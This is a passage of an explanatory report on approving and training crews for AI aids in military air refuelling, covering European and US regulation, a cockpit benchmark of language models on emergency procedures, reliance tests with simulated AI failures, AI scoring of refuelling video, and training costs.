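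Civil aviation may take years to approve what the military already uses. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035. A3R, which does Level 2 work, received its first military approval in 2022.

### What the European proposal asks for

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The rules respond to the EU's AI Act, a general law that entered into force in August 2024, and cover Levels 1 and 2. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone-training website 120magl, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in service, and hybrid AI with a high impact on safety.

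Those exclusions would matter if an air force applied the proposal to its tankers. An automatic boom might fall outside the scope because a boom that strikes a canopy can kill. A language-model assistant that guides a crew through an engine fire might also fall outside it, because Waller's slides give language models as an example of hybrid AI. The framework would then suit planning aids and simple displays better than the aids whose failure could do the most harm.

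For the systems it does cover, the proposal's section on human-centred design calls for the AI to explain its output in a form the user can work with. It also calls for a shared picture of the situation, clear ways to pass tasks between person and machine, and ways to manage errors. Waller's slides show that EASA has moved over-reliance from its ethics guidance into its guidance on human factors. The change is sensible because designers can test whether users check a display far more easily than they can test users' moral character. The slides also list the risk of lost skills and an objective to adapt training to AI.

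In its account for a September 2026 conference, EASA adds that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and that the human role has to include training, alerts, a means of override and a way to recover. These are the right subjects, but none of these accounts gives the number of failures pilots should practise, a minimum number of hours or a pass mark, so an air force would still have to write its own course.

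In one of its principles, EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. For example, if software scores video of a refuelling contact and an instructor also watches every video and scores it separately, a mistake by the software does little harm. But an instructor who has agreed with the software two hundred times may begin to copy its score, so the lighter treatment is safe only while somebody confirms that the independent checking still happens.

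The proposal had not become a rule by 10 September 2026, when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. EASA had also not yet published a second notice, promised for 2026, which will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

The second notice matters more to pilots. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for the whole task, lists the regulations on aircrew and air operations among those due for amendment. Airlines and flight schools must follow these regulations, so a compulsory European requirement for training with AI would probably be added to them.

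EASA released a draft of its third Concept Paper in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends EASA's guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, and to symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. EASA describes operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The nearest refuelling example is Airbus's Auto'Mate project, which planned to use target drones as the receivers. Such an operation has no receiver pilot, so the people to train are those who supervise it from the tanker or the ground.

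Guidance can still bind a particular manufacturer through special conditions, which are requirements that an authority writes for one design because the ordinary rules do not cover it. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects in this way.

### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied more on its existing rules. In a 2024 roadmap for AI safety, it proposed to work within the ordinary certification system, starting with lower-risk uses and extending to others as experience grows. It also distinguished AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning afterwards. EASA's proposal makes the same distinction and excludes AI that keeps learning in service. A manufacturer that wants an AI aid in an American airliner applies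 under the normal airworthiness rules, and the FAA can add special conditions.

The US Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, issued an AI policy in July 2026 that governs the department's own staff. The policy expressly does not apply to AI that regulated companies, such as airlines and aircraft manufacturers, use or develop (DOT (2026)).

The US and European approval systems may not diverge much. The FAA and Boeing were both in the group that helped EASA develop its proposal, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. For a company selling the same aid in both markets, the main difference at present is that Europe has published a detailed draft of the evidence it will ask for.

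### Who approves a military aid

Each state approves its own military aircraft, through its air force, defence ministry or a technical body such as INTA. EASA and the FAA do not decide whether an air force may use an AI aid for refuelling. Tankers like the A330 MRTT start as civil airliners with civil certificates, but a military authority decides whether the crew may use the boom to refuel another aircraft.

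The AI Act also excludes AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sold the same cockpit assistant to a European air force and a European airline, the airline's version would therefore come under the civil rules. The air force could ask to see the evidence from that approval, but that evidence would cover flying between airports and include little about flying 15 m behind a tanker.

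The international text most directly relevant to military training is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a political commitment that the United States launched in 2023 and that no court can enforce. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It covers military AI in general, including decision support, and calls for personnel to be "trained so they sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems", partly to reduce automation bias.

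A lecture would satisfy the declaration's wording, but a warning alone was not enough for most trainees in the Berlin experiments. An air force that takes it seriously would therefore require crews to experience failures in a simulator.

The documents differ a good deal in force:

| Document | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's certification of A3R | Formal military approval | Users of A3R, through its approved limits |
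| EU AI Act | Law, with duties that start in stages | Civil developers and users, with aviation mostly covered through EASA's rules |
| EU regulations on aircrew and air operations | Law, which EASA plans to amend for AI | Civil pilots, airlines and training organisations |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, as of September 2026 | Nobody yet |
| EASA's Concept Papers | Guidance, with the third issue released as a draft | Nobody, unless EASA writes parts into a project's special conditions |
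| FAA roadmap of 2024 | Plan | Nobody |
| US Transportation Department policy of 2026 | Internal policy | The department's staff |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | Political commitment | Endorsing states, but not in law |

No rule requires a tanker squadron outside Europe to follow any of the civil documents, but ignoring them would be unwise because they cover questions that a military authority has to answer anyway.

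### Testing a language model on emergency procedures

A language model is harder to approve than a boom controller because it can produce almost any text and may respond differently to the same situation on another day. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by testing 12 models on 73 emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit. The tasks, such as restarting an engine or dealing with an electrical fire, were set on a single-engine Cessna and a twin-engine Piper.

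The model acts as the pilot who monitors the systems while a human flies. It reads instruments and sets switches, and the simulator changes the aircraft's state only if the model has met the necessary conditions, so reporting that an engine has restarted does not restart it. To pass, the model must reach every goal of the procedure without breaking any safety rule. A violation counts even if the model later corrects it. The researchers took the rules from the two aircraft's handbooks and ran every task three times.

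| Model | Runs that passed | Tasks passed all three times | Runs with no safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 20.5% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

The middle column is the most useful for an approval. If GPT-5.6-sol's failures had been spread evenly at random, it would have passed about 38% of tasks three times in a row (0.726³). It passed 53%, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. An authority could use such a pattern to set limits, by allowing the aid only for procedures that it completes every time in much longer testing.

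In two thirds of failed runs, the model achieved the critical result but left other required steps undone. Models often skipped a step they had performed in another run of the same task. A crew might find such an omission hard to catch because the engine is running again and the emergency seems to be over.

Other failures came from plausible but wrong reasoning. One model left the standby battery off after an electrical fire on the grounds that this was part of the fire procedure, but the handbook required otherwise. Another detected that the fire warning was still on but treated it as left over from a fire that was already out. Several models gave the same wrong reasons on tasks from four types of emergency. GPT-5.6-sol passed only 40% of its runs on those tasks, against 80% on a comparison set. The wrong flap advice in the MIT study was the same sort of mistake.

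The test withheld the text of the emergency procedures, and the models had no tool for looking up a checklist. A real assistant would normally have both, and newer models have probably improved, so these scores may understate how well a product would perform. In other respects the test is easier than real use. The models do not have to answer within seconds, and no pilot interrupts them with a radio call or gives them a wrong reading. No pilot receives their advice either, so the results cannot show how often a crew would catch a mistake. Yuan and colleagues state that the benchmark does not establish that a model is safe for real flying.

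An air force could build a refuelling version of the test from the tanker's manual. In one task, the nozzle would stick in the receiver, and the assistant would fail if it advised raising the boom while the nozzle was stuck, even if the nozzle later came free. The KC-46 accidents show that relying on the manual has a weakness. That tanker's manuals lacked the instruction to centre the controls when a nozzle jams, so a test based on them would have passed an assistant that never mentioned it. The test therefore also has to draw on experienced operators and accident reports to fill gaps in the manual. After that, the assistant needs a second trial with crews in a simulator, including runs in which it gives wrong advice.

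### When the software changes

An approval applies only to the version that the authority examined, because a later version can perform worse. In the scores above, GLM-5.1 passed 30 of the 73 tasks all three times, while its successor, GLM-5.2, passed 15. Runs with a safety violation rose from 8 to 22 out of 219. The update may well have improved the model at other work, but an operator who installed it because it was newer would have had a worse emergency assistant.

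EASA's proposal would forbid systems to learn in service and allow new versions only through a controlled and documented change. Beacon AI updated Murdock by satellite in mid-flight as part of a test programme. If an approved aid were updated the same way, a crew could be switched during a flight from the version it had trained on to one it had never seen.

An update can make training out of date even when it improves the aid. Suppose the first version of an assistant often leaves out the last step of a checklist, and crews learn to look there. The second version completes every checklist but occasionally picks one for the wrong engine. It makes half as many mistakes overall, but crews still check the last step when they should check the title. If an update removes false alarms, pilots who learned to doubt the old warnings may dismiss the new ones.

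Before installing a new version, an air force should run the same tests on it and the current version and compare the failures one by one, since a single score can hide a new kind of error. If the same kinds of failure occur less often, a briefing may be enough. If a new kind appears, or the aid works in a different way, the authority has to review the limits, the instructors have to review the course, and some pilots may need retesting.

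Unchanged software can also end up operating outside its approved conditions. A new type of receiver, or fresh paint around the socket, may cause errors in a vision program that worked well for years. Under EASA's proposal, organisations would choose performance measures and monitor them in service. For an automatic boom, the obvious measures are how often it disconnects unnecessarily and how often operators take over, recorded separately for each receiver type and for day and night.

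## Testing and qualifying the pilot

Approval of an AI aid may depend on crews catching certain faults, so an air force has to find out whether its own pilots and boom operators can catch them. Today's check flights show whether crews can refuel, but they provide much less evidence of whether those crews would notice a frozen speed display.

### How crews qualify today

Boom operators on the US KC-46 begin with a formal course and then train for their squadron's missions. The U.S. Air Force's *KC-46 Aircrew Training* (2021) recommends a supervised refuelling when an operator arrives at the squadron. It requires a separate certification for refuelling fighters, and the first training for this certification must take place in the aircraft. The squadron commander reviews the operator's record before declaring them ready for missions.

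According to the U.S. Air Force's *KC-46 Aircrew Evaluation Criteria* (2021), a boom operator is evaluated on a real refuelling mission and must make at least one contact. The examiner covers at least eight further items in a simulator, including a faulty camera or display, a faulty control stick and a breakaway. The written exams include an open-book exam of 50 to 100 questions, drawn partly from NATO's refuelling doctrine. Crews repeat the evaluation every 17 months.

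The KC-46 can receive fuel as well as give it, so its aircraft commanders must also qualify as receiver pilots. In the test, they have to hold a steady contact and carry out a breakaway from the refuelling position. New copilots do not take this test, and normally need 1,000 flying hours before they can start the aircraft commander course.

Examiners grade tanker pilots partly on numerical limits. For the top grade, the pilot must keep the tanker within 10 knots of its target speed and 200 feet (about 60 m) of its target height. The standard for receiver pilots is vaguer, so two examiners could reasonably grade the same flight differently. The top grade allows "minimal" accidental disconnects, and a lower pass allows "multiple".

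After qualifying, crews have to stay current. The U.S. Air Force (2018) set the number of contacts for boom operators on the older KC-135 tanker. The U.S. Air Force (2019) set an interval for F-16 pilots, who receive fuel by boom.

| Crew member | What keeps them current | Whether simulator contacts count |
|---|---|---|
| KC-135 boom operator, 2018 rules | 15 to 24 contacts every six months, depending on experience, and at least one every two months | Yes, up to three a session, but not for regaining currency after a lapse |
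| F-16 pilot, 2019 rules | One refuelling every 180 days | No |

The U.S. Air Force (2020) later moved the KC-135 figures into a separate memorandum, so the current ones may differ.

A KC-46 crew member who loses currency in a task must perform it under an instructor until they are current again. For certain tasks, a crew member whose currency lapses for more than six months becomes unqualified and needs retraining and a new evaluation.

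Under the 2019 rules, an F-16 pilot could go almost six months without refuelling and still refuel unsupervised. If contacts made using a speed display also counted, that pilot could stay current for years without making an unaided contact.

### Where an AI aid would fit

Examiners grade a KC-46 boom operator on 24 areas, none of which mentions an AI aid. But the U.S. Air Force manual includes a "difference evaluation", which covers only what is new when a crew member moves to an unfamiliar system. An operator who already flies the boom by hand could take this evaluation for an automatic boom such as A3R.

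A difference evaluation has no expiry date, so the operator would take it only once. To keep testing the skill, an air force would have to add failures of the automatic boom to the check that operators repeat every 17 months.

Civil aviation has a similar arrangement. An airline pilot needs a type rating for each type of airliner, which involves a course and a test. If two versions of an aircraft share a type rating, a pilot who moves between them needs only differences training, which can range from a computer lesson to simulator sessions.

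Regulators can underestimate the difference between two versions of an aircraft, as they did with the 737 MAX. Pilots of the previous 737 could at first move to the MAX after a short computer course, but the US regulator required simulator training after the two crashes. A closing-speed display might also look like a minor change, because it only adds a number to the pilot's view. But the amount of testing should depend mainly on what the pilot must do when the aid fails, however small the change to the cockpit.

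Two existing rules could serve as models for testing crews without an aid. KC-46 pilots fly part of their tanker check with the autopilot off, and examiners then allow an extra 5 knots and 100 feet. The U.S. Air Force expects F-16 pilots to fly an approach without the head-up display every 90 days, or every 120 days if they are experienced. Pilots who miss this deadline can keep flying, but they need better weather to land.

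The F-16 rule would suit refuelling well. A pilot who is out of practice at refuelling without the speed display could still refuel in daylight near a base, but not at night over the ocean. The restriction would match the skill the pilot has lost, and the squadron would not have to ground anyone.

### A test of reliance

A check flight with a working aid shows only that a pilot can use good advice. Raees and Papangelis define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. They excluded studies that measured only how often people agreed with an AI, because a person can agree every time without judging its advice.

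A test of reliance therefore needs four kinds of event. The examples below use the hypothetical closing-speed display that also gives advice.

| Event | What happens in the simulator | What the pilot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | The receiver closes at 2 knots and the aid advises "continue". | Continue |
| Wrong advice | The display freezes at 2 knots and the aid advises "continue", but the receiver is closing at 4 knots. | Notice that the boom operator's distance calls come too quickly, and slow down |
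| Missed alert | The receiver speeds up to 4 knots. The display shows this, but the aid gives no warning. | Slow down without a prompt |
| Correct advice that looks wrong | The tanker loses speed. The receiver's pilot has not touched the throttle, but the aid advises "slow down". | Slow down first and look for the reason afterwards |

The last event resembles the October 2022 KC-46 accident, in which the tanker's pilot reduced power without telling anyone. This event matters because a pilot who has just practised catching wrong advice may be too ready to reject a surprising warning.

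A test might have 40 approaches, 28 with ordinary correct advice and four of each of the other kinds. The examiner should spread them over several simulator sessions and vary the number of failures per session, with none in some. Otherwise pilots will learn to expect a failure in every session and wait for it.

Before using an event, the examiner should try it on pilots flying without the aid. If three in ten of them also fail to notice the excess speed, a pilot who misses it with the aid may find closing speed hard to judge. That pilot needs different training from one who could judge it but stopped looking.

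The time a pilot is given to respond should be calculated from the distance available. Suppose a receiver can slow down by half a metre per second every second. If it is closing at 4 knots, it needs about 4.2 m to stop closing, so a pilot who hears the 10 m call has 5.8 m, or 2.8 seconds, to act. At 6 knots it needs about 9.5 m, which leaves less than 0.2 seconds. No pilot could respond that quickly, so the 6-knot case should be left out of the test and handled by warning the pilot earlier or having the system stop the approach itself.

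For each approach, the examiner should record:

- whether the pilot detected the problem, as shown by a call, a throttle movement or a change in where they looked
- how long the pilot took to act, and how much distance was left
- which independent checks the pilot made before acting
- whether the pilot overrode advice that was correct.

Examiners can use the record of a pilot's checks to tell good judgement from luck. A pilot might slow down when the display freezes only because they always approach cautiously. If eye tracking shows that they never looked away from the display, they could still miss the next fault. The examiner should also ask what the pilot saw, since people sometimes look at a reading without taking it in.

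The test must also count needless overrides. Suppose one pilot catches seven of the eight failures (the wrong advice and missed alerts) and stops one of the 28 good approaches. Another catches all eight but stops 14 good approaches. If the test counted only the failures caught, the second pilot would rank higher, even though that pilot rejects half the aid's good advice and would probably eventually switch it off.

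Examiners should score responses to correct warnings separately, because ignoring a correct warning is far more dangerous than stopping a good approach. A pilot who ignores one should practise that situation again before refuelling with the aid, whatever their total score.

### Why the failures belong in a simulator

If 100 pilots each faced five failures near a real tanker and missed 20% of them, the test would cause about 100 missed failures in close formation. Some would end harmlessly, but others could lead to a collision, the very risk the test is meant to measure. In a single-seat fighter, no instructor is aboard to take over.

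A simulator can also give every pilot the same failure in the same conditions, so the examiner can compare them fairly. In the air, one pilot might have a display freeze in smooth daylight and the next in turbulence.

The US Air Force already divides its boom operators' check in this way, testing emergencies in the simulator and requiring at least one contact in the air. It was also cautious when it tried flying the KC-46 with one pilot instead of two in October 2022. The Drive's *KC-46 Pegasus Tanker Flies With A Single Pilot At The Controls* reports that crews first practised extensively in simulators. An instructor pilot then came along as a safety observer, and the first flight stayed in the airfield's circuit, with no refuelling.

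Pilots may behave differently in a simulator, where a collision hurts nobody and they know that someone is watching. A real flight is therefore still useful for checking whether the pilot uses a working aid sensibly and can make a contact without it. An instructor might also freeze the display while the receiver waits at the observation position, where it is not closing on anything. This would show whether the pilot notices the frozen display, but not whether they would notice it soon enough while closing on the tanker.

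The simulator has to reproduce the failure properly. Inspectors certify each KC-46 simulator at least once a year and can withdraw approval for tasks it reproduces poorly, after which crews get no credit for practising those tasks in it. The KC-46 simulator that could not reproduce a jammed nozzle, for example, would not have been valid for testing an operator's response to one. An air force should apply the same rule to AI failures and give no credit for practising them in a simulator that reproduces them poorly.

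Pilots can also increasingly use simulators to get credit for tasks that once required a flight. Under the 2019 F-16 rules, only real flights counted toward night currency, but the U.S. Air Force (2025) changed its training command's version so that simulator sessions count too. This trend helps with reliance tests, provided that crews still make some real contacts.

### How many failures a test needs

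A short test can easily pass a pilot who supervises the AI poorly. If a test includes three AI failures, a pilot who misses 20% of such failures still has a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of catching all three and passing.

Adding failures to the test makes it stricter, but good pilots also begin to fail it. The table shows three pilots' chances of passing when they must catch every failure.

| Failures in the test | Pilot who misses 20% | Pilot who misses 5% | Pilot who misses 1% |
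|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 86% | 97% |
| 8 | 17% | 66% | 92% |
| 14 | 4% | 49% | 87% |
| 29 | 0.2% | 23% | 75% |
| 59 | almost 0 | 5% | 55% |

Suppose an air force wants to show with 95% confidence that a pilot misses fewer than 5% of failures. It needs a test that a pilot with a 5% miss rate would pass no more than 5% of the time. The required number of failures, *n*, is the smallest whole number for which

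*0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05*

A pilot would have to catch 59 failures in a row to show, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below 5%. A pilot who misses 5% of failures has a 5.1% chance of catching 58 in a row and a 4.8% chance of catching 59. To show a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence, the pilot would have to catch 299 in a row.

These numbers are impractical for testing individuals. If one approach in ten contained a failure, 59 failures would take 590 approaches, or about 49 hours in the simulator at five minutes each. A pilot who misses only 1% of failures would fail the test almost half the time. A test that allowed one miss would need 93 failures to support the same claim, and that pilot would pass it 76% of the time.

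Scheduling the failures closer together would save time but distort the results. In the Berlin experiments, people who had just missed one failure became much better at catching the next. By the tenth failure in an afternoon, the test is measuring how well a pilot performs when expecting trouble. The first unannounced failure after a long run of good advice is more informative than several that follow it.

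The test must also include different kinds of failure. Catching 59 frozen displays would not show that the pilot could catch wrong advice, and a separate claim about each kind of failure would need 59 trials of that kind.

The 40-approach test described earlier contains eight failures. If a pilot catches all eight, an examiner can be 95% confident only that the pilot's miss rate is below about 31%. The test is still worth running because it identifies pilots who do not know the procedure or never look away from the display. The certificate should say that the pilot responded correctly to each kind of failure, without giving a miss rate.

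### What a unit's results can show

A unit can gather enough trials much faster by pooling them across pilots. If it gives 59 pilots one unannounced failure each and they all catch it, it has good evidence that its average miss rate for that failure is below 5%. The pilots have to be a fair sample, so the unit cannot test only volunteers or its best crews.

A certification authority needs this figure when it approves an aid on the assumption that crews will catch a certain fault, but the figure does not show that any particular pilot is safe. Suppose three of 60 pilots miss the failure. This could happen because every pilot misses one failure in 20, or because three pilots miss nearly all of them. The first case calls for a better course or a better aid, and the second for retraining those three pilots.

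Even the average is uncertain, because with three misses in 60 trials the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Testing six pilots ten times each would also produce 60 trials, but would reveal less about the unit because one unusually good or bad pilot would have a large effect on the total.

Repeated testing helps to distinguish between pilots. F-16 pilots already go through simulated emergencies every month, in a simulator or around a table, and the squadron grounds those who fall behind. If one simulator session a month could include an unannounced AI failure, each pilot would face 12 such failures a year without a separate test.

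The squadron might then retrain anyone who misses two failures in 12 months. In the first year, this rule would catch about 73% of pilots who miss one failure in five, but only about 2% of those who miss one in 50. It would work far better than a single three-failure test.

A year of results is too little to estimate a good pilot's miss rate precisely. Twelve catches in a row show only that the rate is probably below 22%, and at twelve trials a year, it would take almost five years to reach 59. By then the pilot's habits and the software would both have changed, so the early results might no longer apply.

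Retakes make it easier for a weak pilot to pass by chance. If a test requires catching three failures out of three, a pilot who misses 20% of failures has a 51% chance of passing at the first attempt, but a 76% chance if allowed two attempts. Examiners should keep every result instead of replacing a fail with a later pass. Before a retake, the pilot should retrain on the kind of failure they missed, and the new test should include a different version of it. Under the U.S. Air Force manual, a different examiner should normally conduct a repeated check, which would be sensible here too.

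### Using AI to score refuelling

The US Air Force wants software to take over part of the scoring. In October 2026, it asked small companies to develop AI that would analyse video of KC-46 refuellings. Applications closed on 25 November.

The Vanguard USA reports that the software would track the tanker, the boom or hose, and the receiver, and measure their positions, alignment and closing speed. It should produce a debrief within 15 minutes of receiving the video and agree with experienced instructors at least 95% of the time. The first version would cover three to five types of receiver. A developer could receive up to $2 million over 24 months, and a research institution must do at least 30% of the work.

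Instructors currently score partly from memory and partly by watching video, and TechRadar (2026) notes that they may judge the same manoeuvre differently or overlook a brief error. Software that measured every approach could replace terms like "minimal" and "multiple" disconnects with closing speeds and distances. A prompt debrief would also let crews compare the video with what they remember before their memories change.

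Software could meet the 95% target and still miss every dangerous approach. If 20 of 1,000 contacts include a dangerous approach, software that rated every contact satisfactory would agree with perfect instructors 98% of the time. The air force should set a separate target for dangerous approaches. It should also measure how often two instructors agree when they score independently, because 95% agreement means little if instructors agree with each other on only 85% of contacts.

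Video also shows what the aircraft did but not why the pilot flew it that way. Suppose two receiver pilots follow correct advice and make identical contacts, one after checking the distance calls and the other without looking away from the display. The software would give them the same score, although only the first would be likely to catch a mistake in the advice. Video scoring can improve the assessment of flying, but it cannot replace a reliance test with deliberate failures.

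The scoring software may also be least accurate on the contacts that matter most. In its report for fiscal 2023, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, found that problems with the KC-46's vision system made boom refuelling less effective in certain conditions. If the software uses the same video, it may be less accurate in those conditions too. It should mark such contacts as unscored instead of giving them unreliable scores, and the air force should count the unscored contacts.

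Examiners may start copying the software's scores, just as pilots may over-rely on an aid. The 15-minute target makes this more likely, because a busy instructor will be tempted to use the software's assessment as a first draft of their own.

Over-reliance would also make the software look better than it is. Suppose the software and instructors score 1,000 contacts independently and disagree on 50. If instructors then start to see the software's scores first and accept them all, recorded agreement will rise from 95% to 100% even though the software has not improved. The air force will also lose the evidence it needs to find the software's mistakes.

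To prevent this, instructors should record their own score before seeing the software's, at least for check flights and a random sample of other contacts. A unit could also test its instructors by occasionally showing them a deliberately wrong score, then correcting it before it reaches anyone's record. If the unit altered one score in 50, an instructor who reviews 500 contacts a year would see ten wrong scores. No pilot should pass or fail on the software's score alone.

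### Retesting after an update

Pilots and operators may need a new test when the aid changes, even if they were tested recently. If an update introduces a new kind of failure, they should experience that failure in the simulator before using the new version. If the aid takes over another task, such as deciding when to extend the boom, the crew needs a full difference evaluation, including a contact without the aid.

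The KC-46's new cameras are not an AI aid, but they will be an early case of a system change that calls for a retest. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *KC-46 Plan Vows Readiness Boost but Vision System Slips to 2028*, the air force now expects to certify them in the last three months of 2027, one quarter later than planned. The Drive reported in 2022 that operators relied heavily on workarounds for the current cameras. A retest should therefore check that operators have dropped habits that the new picture makes unnecessary or harmful. Because the air force cannot convert every tanker at once, some operators may have to stay qualified on both systems.

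The scoring software would need retesting at the same time, since its accuracy on video from the old cameras might not carry over to the new ones.

A squadron is too small to find out by itself whether an update has made its crews worse at catching failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 15%, testers would need about 140 trials with each version. Several squadrons would have to use the same simulator events and combine their results.

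Between tests, a unit can monitor how often crews override the aid in real refuelling, but this figure is hard to interpret alone. If overrides fall from ten per 1,000 contacts to four after an update, the aid may have improved, or crews may have stopped checking it. The monthly simulator failures can help show which. If crews still catch as many as before, the aid has probably improved. If they catch fewer, the unit should bring retraining forward rather than wait for the next check flight.

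## What the training costs and whether AI lowers the bill

Courses, simulated failures, unaided contacts and retests after updates all cost money. Flying is by far the most expensive part of refuelling practice, so AI could reduce the total cost only if crews needed fewer practice flights or could do more of their practice on the ground.

### What goes on the bill

Live refuelling practice takes two aircraft, and the air force pays for both. The US Department of War's *FY 2026 Reimbursable Rates* lists the hourly flying rates that parts of the American military have charged each other since October 2025. These rates cover operation and maintenance, including fuel, but exclude crew pay and the price of the aircraft. The receiver burns the fuel it takes on, so a budget that already counts the receiver's flying hours should not add that fuel again.

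Time away from other duties also costs money. The Department of War's *Military Composite Standard Pay and Reimbursement Rates* puts the annual cost of an Air Force captain at $199,393 from October 2026, including housing and pension. That is about $113 per hour worked, using the allowance for leave and holidays that the department applies when it bills foreign governments.

| Item | Price | What it covers |
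|---|---|---|
| KC-46A tanker | $15,096 an hour (fiscal 2026) | Operation and maintenance |
| KC-135R tanker | $20,959 an hour (fiscal 2026) | The same |
| F-16C fighter | $14,818 an hour (fiscal 2026) | The same |
| F-35A fighter | $18,600 an hour (fiscal 2026) | The same |
| B-52H bomber | $66,003 an hour (fiscal 2026) | The same |
| Captain, as trainee or instructor | About $113 an hour (fiscal 2027) | Pay and benefits |
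| Experienced sergeant, such as a boom operator | About $75 an hour (fiscal 2027) | Pay and benefits |

Course development and retraining after updates have no standard price, because they depend on the aid and how often its maker changes it.

The aircraft rates are averages, and some are odd. The Navy's F-16C costs $5,993 an hour and its two-seat F-16D costs $57,755, while the Air Force charges the same rate for both. The Navy may be spreading large fixed costs over very few F-16D flying hours. Averages also exaggerate what an air force saves by cancelling a single flight, because it saves the fuel but a maintenance contract may cost the same.

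Tanker hours are scarce as well as expensive. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for the US Congress, found that the tanker fleet missed its availability standards from 2019 to 2025. If simulators free some tanker hours, commanders will probably use those hours for other missions, which is valuable but leaves the bill unchanged.

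Training a pilot from the beginning costs much more. Sandboxx's *How much does it cost to train an Air Force pilot?* reproduces 2019 estimates from RAND, an American research organisation. In 2018 dollars, the cost was $1.2 million for a KC-135 pilot, $5.6 million for an F-16 pilot, $10.2 million for an F-35A pilot and $10.9 million for an F-22 pilot. These estimates include the student's pay and housing, flying hours and the upkeep of the training aircraft, from the first screening flights to the course on the frontline aircraft. Refuelling is a small part of this training, so the figures don't show what a refuelling course costs. They are more useful as a guide to what an air force loses when a trained pilot leaves or dies.

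### What simulators have saved so far

The US Air Force has published several estimates of the savings from its simulator for KC-135 boom operators. Before the simulator entered service, *Flying simulators into the future with a boom* (Atkins) reported that it would remove two flights, or 11 flying hours, from each student's course and save about $180,000 per student. That would total $23.4 million a year at the maximum of 130 students. *BOWST preps students for refueling mission* (Davis) later reported that the simulator had replaced three flights and saved $217,603 per student. Each student completes 16 simulator sessions before flying. *Boom sim keeps Airmen proficient, saves millions* (Daniello, 2015) reported that the simulator helps save $35 million a year across the Air Force.

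All three are Air Force press articles, and none explains whether the saving accounts for the cost of the simulators. Their figures also fit poorly with other prices from the same service. Atkins's figures imply about $16,400 per flying hour. Schwier-Morales's *Weapon system trainer to save taxpayer's dollars* gives just over $49,000 for an eight-hour tanker flight, or about $6,100 an hour. A National Guard article gives more than $11,000 an hour. Different years may explain part of the gap, and Atkins may have included the cost of the receiver aircraft, which Schwier-Morales left out. At the lowest price, 11 fewer hours would save about $67,000 per student.

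Even so, the saving is probably real. Schwier-Morales puts the simulator's price at about $600 an hour. If each of the 16 sessions lasted three hours, they would cost about $29,000 per student, less than half the lowest estimate. Buying the equipment costs extra. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a $78.4 million contract to develop the training system for the newer KC-46, including simulators and course material.

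The US Air Force has left such costs out before. GAO's *Air Force Training* (2012) examined a plan to save $1.7 billion over five years, mainly by flying less and using simulators more. The Air Force had counted the flying hours it would save, but not the travel to simulators, the contractors who run them or the extra simulators it would need. Boom operators in one National Guard unit, for example, had to travel to a base in Illinois twice a year until they got their own simulator. In an earlier audit, GAO also found that the Air Force often used simulators for far fewer hours than it was paying for, which made each hour of actual training more expensive.

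### Which practice can move to the ground

By 2012, the command responsible for American tankers was doing about half of its aircrew training in simulators, but its crews still had to practise refuelling periodically in the air. GAO said one reason was that fighter pilots and tanker crews saw different things in their separate simulators.

Simulators have improved since then. In *Fast-Jet Pilot Training Modernisation Choices*, a study for the British think tank RUSI that draws on visits to training units in several air forces, Bronk (2026) found them much cheaper than flying and excellent for practising procedures and technical failures. However, they still generally give a poor sense of distance and closing speed, which makes them unsuitable for teaching close formation, the skill that matters most here.

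Training for a closing-speed display therefore has two parts. A pilot can practise counting the seconds between the boom operator's distance calls just as well on the ground. But judging speed from how fast the tanker grows in the windscreen depends on the cue that simulators reproduce badly. Before moving that practice to the simulator, an air force should ask experienced pilots to estimate closing speeds both there and in the air, and compare their errors.

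Virtual reality headsets are a cheaper alternative to full simulators. Gouedy, Fendley and Wolf (2024), in *B-52 Pilots in Focus*, studied one at an American bomber base whose training unit otherwise has to teach refuelling in the aircraft. They tracked where pilots looked during ten simulated flights, five by instructors and five by students. Instructors took about one second on average to first look at the main visual reference on the tanker, an antenna and a white line, while students took 21 seconds.

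Flying performance in the headset separated experts from beginners less clearly. Gouedy and colleagues report that instructors stayed connected to the boom for an average of 10 minutes 19 seconds, compared with 7 minutes 12 seconds for students. But they left out an instructor who managed only 1 minute 22 seconds, while keeping a student who managed 57 seconds. With all ten pilots included, the instructors' average falls to 8 minutes 32 seconds and the gap shrinks from about three minutes to 80 seconds, which could easily be chance in such a small group. They did not test whether the students then refuelled better in a real B-52, so their suggestion that headsets could cut costs remains unproven.

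To measure whether skill carries over, researchers can teach one group entirely in the air and let another practise on the ground first. Both groups then fly until they reach the same standard, and the researchers calculate

*flying hours saved per simulator hour = (flying hours without the simulator − flying hours after using it) ÷ simulator hours*

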